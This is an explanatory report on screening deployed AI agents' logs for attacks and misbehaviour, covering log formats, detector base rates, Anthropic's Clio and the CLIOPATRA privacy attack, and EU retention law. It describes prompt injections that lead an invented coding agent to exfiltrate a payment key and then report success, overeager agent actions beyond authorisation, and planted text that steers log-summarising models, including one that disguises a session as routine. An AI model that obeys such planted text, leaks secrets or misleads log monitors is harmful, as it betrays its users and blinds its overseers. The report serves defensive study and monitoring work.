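# Screening the Logs of Deployed AI Agents for Attacks and Misbehaviour

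## What an agent's log records, and why rare attacks are hard to find in it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, to work towards a user's goal over many steps. The software around the model keeps a log of the user's messages, the model's requests to use a tool (tool calls), what each tool returned, and sometimes the model's reasoning. A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for a user, and is the usual unit of counting.

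Companies that build or run agents search stored logs for attacks on the agents and misbehaviour by the agents or their users. This screening is retrospective, since it happens after the agent has acted. It is hard because logs are bulky and often incomplete, and because attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, even from a detector with good scores.

### One session, step by step

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade an online shop's payment library and to follow a migration guide on a public forum. The agent fetches the page, which contains ordinary advice and, in white text on a white background, an instruction for AI agents to send the project's settings file to a "compatibility checker" at an outside address. The agent opens the settings file, which holds the secret key to the shop's payment account, and sends the contents to that address with a shell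 command. It then edits the code, runs the tests and reports that the upgrade is complete.

A similar attack works on a real product. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed.

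How much of the invented session an investigator could recover depends on which log survives. Claude Code writes a transcript to the developer's disk, and an organisation can also switch on an export of events to a central monitoring system. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the manual for an open-source tool that collects these transcripts, describes the files, and Anthropic's documentation lists the exported fields. If the invented agent kept its logs the same way, they would hold roughly the following.

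| Step | Transcript on disk | Exported events, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | Full text | Time and length; text redacted |
| Agent fetches the forum page | Address requested, and the page's text as the agent received it, white sentence included | Name of the tool, size of its input and result, duration |
| Agent opens the settings file | File path and contents, key included | Name of the tool, sizes, duration |
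| Agent posts the file | Full shell command, with the outside address | "Bash", whether the call ran without error, and how it got permission |
| Agent reports to the developer | Full text | Length; text redacted |

An investigator with the full transcript can read the whole attack. The default export shows only a web fetch, a file read and a shell command, which ordinary programming also produces. Administrators can add prompts, tool inputs and tool contents to the export, but Anthropic leaves each of these settings off by default. The industry's common format has the same default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the conversation's identifier and the name of the operation in the standard record, but make message contents opt-in and warn that they probably include sensitive data. In the invented session, for example, the full transcript contains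 a second copy of the stolen key.

Even in the thin export, every event that follows from a single request carries the same identifier, so an operator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response to that request. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* recommends doing this to investigate incidents.

Full transcripts can also be misread. Claude Code's format records the result of a tool call in a line labelled "user", which Pearce, in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, calls the format's most counterintuitive detail. A search for what "the user" wrote would therefore also return the forum page, including the planted sentence. Other fields mark which messages came from a person, but a program has to search the right records to find them all. On the developer's machine that Apache SkyWalking examined, a third of all human messages existed only in a separate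 type of record, for text typed while the agent was already busy.

The same measurements give an idea of where the evidence is, though they cover one machine and may not carry over to others. Tool results made up 38.1% of about 1,100 megabytes of records, tool inputs 6.8%, and the text that people and the model wrote to each other 3.0%. In the invented session, the planted sentence is in a tool result and the theft is in a tool input. Someone who read only the conversation would see a polite request and a report of success, and would miss both. Reasoning text, which might explain why the agent posted the file, came to only 0.1 megabytes, because Claude Code usually stores reasoning blocks without their text. An agent can also hand part of a job to helper agents, which have their own files. Listing the obvious folder found only 107 of these files, while a full search found 2,910.

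### Naming what went wrong

The planted sentence is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker puts in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone other than its user. The *prompt injection* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to joining untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. The model receives the developer's request and the forum page as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from content the agent is only meant to read. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term agent hijacking for cases where the planted text reaches an agent through data and causes harmful actions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) cites two demonstrations on real products. In one, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal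 data to an attacker without a click from the user. In the other, text left in a public GitHub issue led an agent to leak the contents of private repositories.

The shell command that posts the key is data exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), quoting NIST, defines as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". If the developer had asked for a copy of the settings file on the company's backup server, the log would contain a nearly identical command, but it wouldn't be exfiltration because the transfer was authorized.

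A policy violation is a breach of the rules of the provider or of the organisation that deploys the agent. If the shop forbids its agents to open files that contain credentials, the agent commits a violation when it opens the settings file, one step before the exfiltration. Opening the file would be a violation even if the key were never sent anywhere. Users can commit violations too. A user who has an agent build a fake bank login page breaks the provider's rules, even though the agent does exactly what the user asks.

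Even without the planted sentence, the agent might search the disk when the tests fail because the payment service refuses the connection, find a colleague's key in another project and use it. This is an overeager action, a step that an agent takes to finish its task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. No attacker is involved, but in a list of tool calls it can look very much like the attack, because in both cases an agent opens a file it should not have opened. To tell them apart, a reader has to trace the action back to what prompted it, which requires the request and the tool results. A default export leaves out both.

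### Exposure, attempt, completed action, harm

Reports about attacks on agents often give a single number of "attacks", and that number can stand for four quite different things.

Exposure means that planted text reached the model, not just that it was on a page. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions hidden in different ways. The software that turned the page into plain text dropped the two hidden in an HTML comment and an image description. The other four, including one in white-on-white text, reached the model as ordinary page text. The agent's log would therefore show four planted instructions where a scan of the web page would count six.

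An attempt is a step by the agent towards the attacker's goal, and it counts even if something stops it. In Claude Code's export, a call that the user rejects has a decision event but no result event, so attempts stopped at the permission prompt can be counted separately. Researchers who test agents on synthetic attacks also separate attempts from successes. According to *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the WASP benchmark for web agents has one score for agents that the injection diverts at any point and another for agents that finish the injected task. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise records whether an agent clicks a planted button or link, and separately whether the attacker's goal has been achieved at the end of the run. Together, the two scores distinguish agents that ignored the attack from agents that acted on it but didn't finish the attacker's task.

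A completed action has taken effect in the world outside the model. Whether an attack counts as completed depends heavily on how strict the check is. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking and office tasks, counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the exact goal with the right details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that a transfer to the wrong account therefore counts as a failure, although the agent was plainly trying to obey the attacker. A score of zero can also mislead. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed no attacks under its default instructions, but the logs showed that it had often put off financial actions because details were missing, which does not necessarily mean it had recognised an attack. Some effects are temporary, and Huang and colleagues check separately for those that are gone by the end of a run, but the leak of a key cannot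 be undone.

It is harder to tell whether an attack was completed from real logs than on a benchmark, where software can inspect the simulated bank. Apache SkyWalking warns that a transcript without an error flag does not prove that a tool call succeeded. The agent's later behaviour doesn't help much either, because an agent can carry out the attacker's instructions and then return to the user's task, as the one in the invented example does.

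Harm is what happens to people and organisations as a result of an attack or misbehaviour, for instance when a thief uses a shop's stolen payment key to issue refunds to their own account. An agent's log hardly ever records it. The log may show the key being stolen, but the key might have been a dummy for testing, or the shop might have replaced it that evening. Evidence of harm has to come from elsewhere, in this case from the payment company or the shop's accounts.

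These counts have no fixed ratio to one another. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks containing injections. With their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise the wording over up to 64 attempts, they succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. A log with many exposures but few completed actions may therefore mean that the agents resist well, or only that the attackers have not yet tried hard. These percentages come from synthetic attacks and do not measure frequency in real use.

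### Searching afterwards and blocking in advance

The obvious alternative to screening logs is to check each tool call before it runs and block the dangerous ones. Such a check could have protected the key in the invented session. But it has to work quickly, using only what has happened so far, and each false alarm delays someone's work. When the agent opens the settings file, there is little sign of an attack, because programs need settings and an upgrade is a normal reason to look at them.

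Retrospective screening can use the whole session, and the sequence of page, file and outside address is much easier to interpret when it is complete. It can also use evidence from later events or other sessions. Suppose the developer complains two days later about strange refunds. The provider finds the outside address in the log, searches for it across other accounts, and finds forty more sessions, most of which had looked like routine uploads of debugging data. Once the provider knows the wording of the planted sentence, it can rescreen logs from the weeks before anyone had heard of that sentence.

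Apache SkyWalking's collector can read sessions from before it was installed, but only if their logs still exist. In one developer's prompt history, 330 of the 345 session identifiers had no surviving transcript, because Claude Code deletes old ones.

*AgentTracer* (2026) tested how well software can reconstruct an attack from a stored log, using 300 execution logs from each of two benchmarks. The system links each action to the stated intention behind it and follows the chain back to the text that started it. On average it detected 97.34% of injections and identified the right entry point in 94.17% of cases. Some of the errors arose because agents also took overeager actions that strayed from the user's request when there was no injection. Both benchmarks were built around attacks, whereas a real archive is nearly all harmless work, and the detection rate does not measure how many false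 alarms that work would cause.

Searching logs can also take very little computation. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) used a small classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on 19 simple features of a session's tool calls. The classifier takes microseconds per session, needs no access to the language model, and runs on logs that agent software already produces. The paper warns that this efficiency is not evidence of adequate precision, and reports that harmless messages that drew on the agent's stored memory always produced the suspicious pattern. It recommends using such a detector for sorting cases and for forensic work, followed by an inspection of recipients and contents.

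Searching the logs cannot undo an agent's action. After finding the theft, the provider can tell the shop to cancel the key and can add the forum page to a blocklist, but neither step reverses what the thief has already done with the key.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Three measures describe a detector. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. The first two are properties of the detector on a given kind of data, while precision depends as well on the base rate, the share of all items that contain the thing sought. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

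precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 sessions, 100 contain an attack. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of those 100 sessions, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sessions would contain an attack, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer who opened the flagged sessions in random order would read about 112 for every real attack.

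Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 1.0%. To make half the alarms real at the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. These figures count sessions in which an agent was exposed to an attack, whether or not it complied. If 4% of the exposed agents complied, which is the highest figure for unrevised injections in *BrowseSafe++*, the million sessions would include only four with a compliant agent. The same detector's precision in finding those four would be below 0.04%.

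The same problem arises in detecting computer break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system. The worked example, reproduced in lecture slides from UBC (2012), has one security officer, 1,000,000 audit records a day and one or two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 of their records but had a false-positive rate of 1% would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. In an earlier version of the paper, Axelsson (1999) put the necessary false-positive rate at around 1 in 100,000, which in this example means about ten false alarms a day alongside the 20 true ones.

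False alarms add up over an agent's session, because many detectors judge one tool result at a time and a session can contain dozens. If each of 50 harmless results has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, about 39% of harmless sessions will have at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares injection detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a 1% false-positive rate, and also counts tasks with at least one flagged result. The paper sets the threshold for that rate on the same harmless data it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better. In use, an operator has to set the threshold in advance, on data that may not resemble later traffic.

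The usual remedy is to screen in two stages. A fast filter checks everything, and a slower, more thorough judge, typically a language model prompted to read the log, examines only what the filter flagged. Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code works roughly this way. Suppose the judge in the invented example keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Attacked sessions | Harmless sessions | Share attacked |
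|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the careful judge | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The resource-intensive reading now covers 10,089 sessions instead of a million, and people review about 181, nearly half of which are real attacks. However, nine more attacks are missed, which lowers overall recall to 81%.

The weak point in this calculation is the judge's 1% false-positive rate. It applies to harmless sessions that the filter has already flagged, and those are unusual sessions, such as a security engineer testing injections on purpose or a developer who really does send settings files to an outside service. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions may well flag far more of these. If it kept 20% of the filter's false alarms, about 2,000 would remain beside the 81 true ones, and precision would fall back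 to 4%.

Recall is also much harder to check than precision. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the alarms, but the 19 missed attacks are scattered among the 999,819 sessions that raised no alarm. A reviewer reading those sessions at random would find about one attack in every 53,000. To get a usable estimate of what a detector misses, reviewers therefore need a better way to choose sessions than random sampling.

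## How Clio finds patterns in conversations without people reading them

Random sampling would hardly ever turn up an attack, so a provider might instead have a language model read a very large number of logs and show people only what the logs have in common. Anthropic built such a system for chats with its assistant, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to discover uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for, without staff reading millions of private conversations. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and also applies it to agents. It is good at finding things that many people do but much worse at finding a single attacked session, partly because of its privacy rules.

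### From a conversation to a labelled group

Clio takes a sample of conversations and answers questions about each one, such as what the user wants from the assistant. Each answer is called a facet. Software computes the simple facets, such as the number of turns. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) writes each of the others in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out proper nouns and anything else that identifies a person.

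Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses the numbers to divide the answers into *k* groups. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 answers from each remaining group and 50 similar answers from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description that distinguish the group from its neighbours. It also grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 3 means the details might narrow someone down to a few thousand people, and Clio removes anything graded below 3.

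Finally, a model sorts the groups, which can number in the thousands, into broader ones. In one chat from WildChat, a public collection, a user asks how to use less GPU capacity when fine-tuning a language model. Clio files this under technical guidance on language models, then under machine learning, and then under the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst starts at the top and works down. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 pays for the small model's first pass over the conversations.

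### How well the groups match the conversations

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio recovered the right topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, it did so for 84%. They attribute part of the drop to the model's tendency to avoid such subjects, which also made the test chats worse.

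In a manual review of real conversations, 96% of 200 summaries were accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. Agent sessions are often long, so their summaries may have the same problem. In the same review, about 3% of 5,904 group assignments put a conversation in a group where it did not clearly belong.

To measure privacy, the researchers ran the automated grader on 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, and it gave none of the group descriptions a grade of 3 or below. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but the researchers made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into clean descriptions. The test did not include descriptions that an attacker had shaped to get past the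 grader.

### Finding abuse and checking classifiers

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum group size and the privacy grading, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff see these results. They can open the conversations in a suspicious group, so people do read some conversations when Clio is used this way.

One large group of conversations came from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a simple text search would have missed. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically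 based on Clio's groups.

Clio can also show where an existing classifier goes wrong. Claude scored each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Tamkin and colleagues then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the groups where the two measures disagreed pointed to classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of requests for unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

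This comparison treats Claude's scores as correct. In a separate check on 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers, which is good but leaves room for error. The disagreements between Claude and the classifiers are therefore worth investigating, but they do not measure the classifiers' real error rates. The comparison would also miss any type of harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

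### From chats to tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies the same approach to agents. Its broadest dataset is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk (how much harm could follow if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working). The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

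Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

One of the riskiest groups, titled "Implement API key exfiltration backdoors disguised as legitimate development features", had an average risk of 6.0 and an average autonomy of 8.0. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent exfiltrations were safety evaluations. The company could not tell whether an action had real effects, such as whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place.

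The researchers also had no reliable way to link API calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call without the full sequence around it. In the previous section's invented attack, they would see a page fetch, a file read and an upload but couldn't connect them. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, but people approved fewer of their agents' actions in advance, so searching the logs afterwards matters more.

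The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. Claude could answer "not inferable", and the researchers compared its labels with internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying API calls by hand. The accuracy figures from 2024 do not establish that these labels are accurate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that those figures apply to conversation topics, and that the 2024 paper did not validate judgements about a model's behaviour.

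The appendix accompanied a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations. METR's were from Claude Code. The appendix explains how the labels can mislead:

- If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and has no option for "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time.
- The prompts favour descriptions of harm, so a group's title can sound worse than its typical conversation. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice".
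- Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so the size of a group is a poor measure of how common something is.

Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure frequency and open-ended groups to understand what those categories contain. The outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers by reading the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. METR partly addressed this by comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers. The method is still in regular use, and Anthropic has also used it to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people.

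### Recovering private facts with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an outsider can make Clio reveal what a particular person told Claude. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease is in their medical history.

Suppose that Clio requires at least 50 conversations in a group. The attacker uses ordinary accounts to plant 49 chats that mention the known details, so that k-means is likely to group them with the target's chat. Each planted chat also contains a prompt injection, which instructs the first model to copy a passage word for word. That passage is itself an instruction to the second model to include medical history in the group's description. If the target's chat joins the other 49, the group is just large enough to appear, and its description names the disease. Otherwise, the group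 is too small and Clio drops it. The minimum size therefore helps the attacker, because a visible group suggests that the target's chat is in it.

Researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, using 1,000 WildChat chats and 100 artificial medical chats as targets, one at a time. With Claude models, a simple text search of the descriptions gave the right disease for 34% of targets, and a search aided by a language model gave it for 39%. Guessing from the known details alone was right for 22%. When the researchers answered only if a matching group appeared, they got answers for 17% of targets, all of them correct. With Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed the prompts, they got answers for 65% of targets, and 98.4% of those answers were correct.

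Annamalai and colleagues showed the privacy grader 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible grade, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. In a version for programming chats, the attack recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 requests. Each request told the model to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the keys easier to extract.

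The attack succeeds far less often as the dataset grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five of the target's symptoms, the attack extracted the disease for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 chats, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, has staff review every description before release, and takes a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. If it sampled 1% of conversations, for example, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 1% chance of being included. Anthropic also gave the pilot's results to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The team did link one group to a popular open-source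 project, and in response Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider planted chats, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance. Ted, a privacy consultant, adds in the blog post *Research highlight* that specialists have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can add their own records. Ted also accepts that Clio may be safe enough in practice, partly on the assumption that Anthropic does not publish the data. However, Anthropic published the pilot's group descriptions in August 2026. The experiments show that Clio's design cannot guarantee privacy, but the risk to any one person in a large, sampled release looks small.

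The attack also matters for anyone who uses a model to search logs, because it worked by placing text in a conversation that controlled what the models wrote about that conversation. In a stealthier version, the group's description looked like a request for a paper about covid-19. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent could add a sentence telling whatever model later reads the log to describe the session as routine.

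### What a formal guarantee costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change what a system publishes. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. A system *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

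When ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without your conversation, so nobody can learn much about you from the output. This holds no matter what an attacker already knows. Systems usually provide this guarantee by adding random noise to counts. Noise of a few units hides a count of one but makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000.

Tamkin and colleagues thought this approach would be difficult to apply to Clio because its output is free text. At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a way to do it in *URANIA*. Their system resembles Clio, but it groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm and picks out each group's common keywords from noisy counts. A model then writes the group's description from those keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that applied the system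 to real users' prompts, notes that the system's privacy does not depend on a model removing every private detail.

The cost falls on rare findings, and the definition shows how heavily. Imagine a detail, such as an attacker's web address, that could appear in the output only if some conversation contains it. With no such conversation, its chance of appearing is zero. With one, the definition allows a chance of at most exp(ε) × 0 + δ, which is just δ. Applying the rule again for each further conversation gives a limit for *k* of them:

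δ × (1 + exp(ε) + exp(2ε) + … + exp((*k* − 1)ε))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the limits are as follows.

| Conversations that contain the detail | Highest possible chance that it appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 11 | 35% |

No algorithm can beat these limits, and a real system may do considerably worse. If a system chooses its keywords from a fixed public list, the noise gives a keyword some chance of appearing even when no conversation matches it.

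This happened when Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of URANIA that used a list of diseases. At ε = 25 with Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio, because URANIA sometimes named an unrelated disease. At ε = 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%. Both values of ε give very weak privacy guarantees. Even at ε = 25, differential privacy allows one conversation to make an output about 72 billion times more likely, so the protection in this test came from the noise.

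Evidence on the quality of the results is mixed. In the Google study, evaluators preferred URANIA's descriptions to those of a system without the privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues point to the original evaluation's finding that URANIA covers noticeably fewer topics, even with weak privacy settings. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods, notes that earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time. This is a real limitation for screening agents, because often only the combination of steps is suspicious.

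URANIA's guarantee also covers a single conversation rather than a whole person, so a developer with 40 sessions in the data would have much weaker protection, as if ε were 40 times larger.

### Why a single attacked session disappears

At its first step, Clio would probably miss the attack in the invented session from the previous section. When asked what the user wanted, the small model would write that a developer wanted help upgrading a payment library. This summary would be accurate but would leave out the planted sentence and the stolen key, so k-means would group the session with other library upgrades.

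It might be better to ask whether the agent followed instructions from a web page, but the group of attacks would then be too small. At the earlier example's rate of 100 attacks per million sessions, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25. Even if all 25 were in one group, a minimum size of 50 would remove it. Anthropic sometimes merges small groups instead of dropping them, but then the attacks would share a description with other sessions. Anthropic's planned higher minimums would improve privacy but hide more of these attacks.

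Switching off the minimum, as Anthropic does for safety work, only partly helps. The model that describes a group is given only 50 of the group's summaries, so one odd session in a group of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being among them. Its prompt also requires a title that reflects most of the group, not just one or two members. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help an attacker work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

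The forty sessions that sent data to the same address suit Clio better, since they come from many accounts and share a pattern. But the first model is told to leave out proper nouns, so it would probably omit the address, which is the clearest link between the sessions. An ordinary text search would find the sessions at once if someone already knew the address.

Grouping is more useful once another method has narrowed the logs down. Clio can first check every conversation against a yes-or-no question and group only those that pass, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US election to look for political misuse. The same approach could work on a detector's alarms. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 10,089 sessions, of which only 90 contained an attack. Grouping might show that thousands of the false alarms came from security engineers testing their own agents. Reviewers could then set those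 sessions aside together, but they would also set aside any real attack that looked like such a test.

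## How long agent logs may be kept and who may read them

A provider can only search the logs it still has. In the European Union, the AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. Providers' contracts often limit log retention to 30 days, and for some customers they allow none.

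### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging rules cover only high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The Act would not require anyone to keep the logs of the coding agent in the invented session, because upgrading a shop's payment library would not make it a high-risk system.

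The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after release, and let the companies that use the system watch how it operates. The article specifies the exact contents of the records only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It leaves open whether an agent's log must include the text of each web page the agent fetches or only the fact that it fetched the page.

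Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and both apply unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

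The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. This comes close to a duty to screen logs, although the article doesn't name a method. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft of one shop's payment key would probably not count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition requires consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

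Most of this is not yet in force. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules in Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Before those dates, the Act does not require any company to keep an agent's logs for six months.

The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists as applicable since 2 August 2026. These articles probably have little effect so far, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission issued draft guidance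 on incident reports in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments, says the final version had not appeared.

### Justifying security screening under the GDPR

The AI Act leaves data-protection law in force, as the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms. Three of the GDPR's principles matter most for logs:

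- **Purpose limitation:** a company must state why it collects personal data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose.
- **Data minimisation:** it may hold only the data that this purpose requires.
- **Storage limitation:** it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires.

These principles are hard to apply to agent logs, because an agent copies whatever it reads into its log and nobody knows in advance which part an investigator will need.

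An operator needs one of the legal bases listed in the GDPR to screen logs lawfully. The most suitable is usually "legitimate interests", which requires the operator to show that it has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The first condition is easy to meet because the GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

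Necessity is harder to show. An operator that wants to keep full transcripts for six months should be able to explain why keeping them for 30 days, or keeping a less detailed record, would miss attacks. Evidence that attacks often take months to be discovered would support its case, but a general feeling that old logs might be useful one day is not enough. Once the AI Act's retention rules apply, operators of high-risk systems can also point to a legal obligation, but only for the logs that those rules require.

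The stated purpose for collecting logs also limits their later use. An operator that collected logs for security needs a separate justification to train a model on them, even to make the model safer.

Agent logs can contain personal data about people outside the company that uses the agent. If an agent sorts a manager's inbox and one email is from a customer whose payment is late because of an illness, the log will contain the customer's name and health information. The customer has no contract with the AI provider and may not know that an agent read the email. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then protect those people in other ways, for example by publishing a notice.

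The health information is a more serious problem because legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify processing it. The processing must also fall under one of a short list of exceptions, none of which explicitly covers security screening. An operator can use software to mask these details before storing the logs, but the software may also mask evidence of an attack.

A coding agent's log shows when a developer worked, what they asked for and which of the agent's actions they rejected. Employers can rarely rely on employees' consent to collect or read these logs, because employees are not in a good position to refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his private messages, partly because the employer had not told him in advance how far the monitoring went. In Germany, works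 councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

An employer that keeps logs for security should therefore give its security team access to them, record each time someone opens a log, and keep the logs out of performance reviews.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep

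The table shows each company's usual terms for businesses that build on its models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took effect in June 2026. OpenAI's terms date from November 2026 and Google's from 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for training | Only with explicit permission | Only if the customer opts in | Not for paid use |
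| Normal retention | 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Human access | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | Possible, unless the customer has a stricter arrangement | Authorised staff, after an automated flag |
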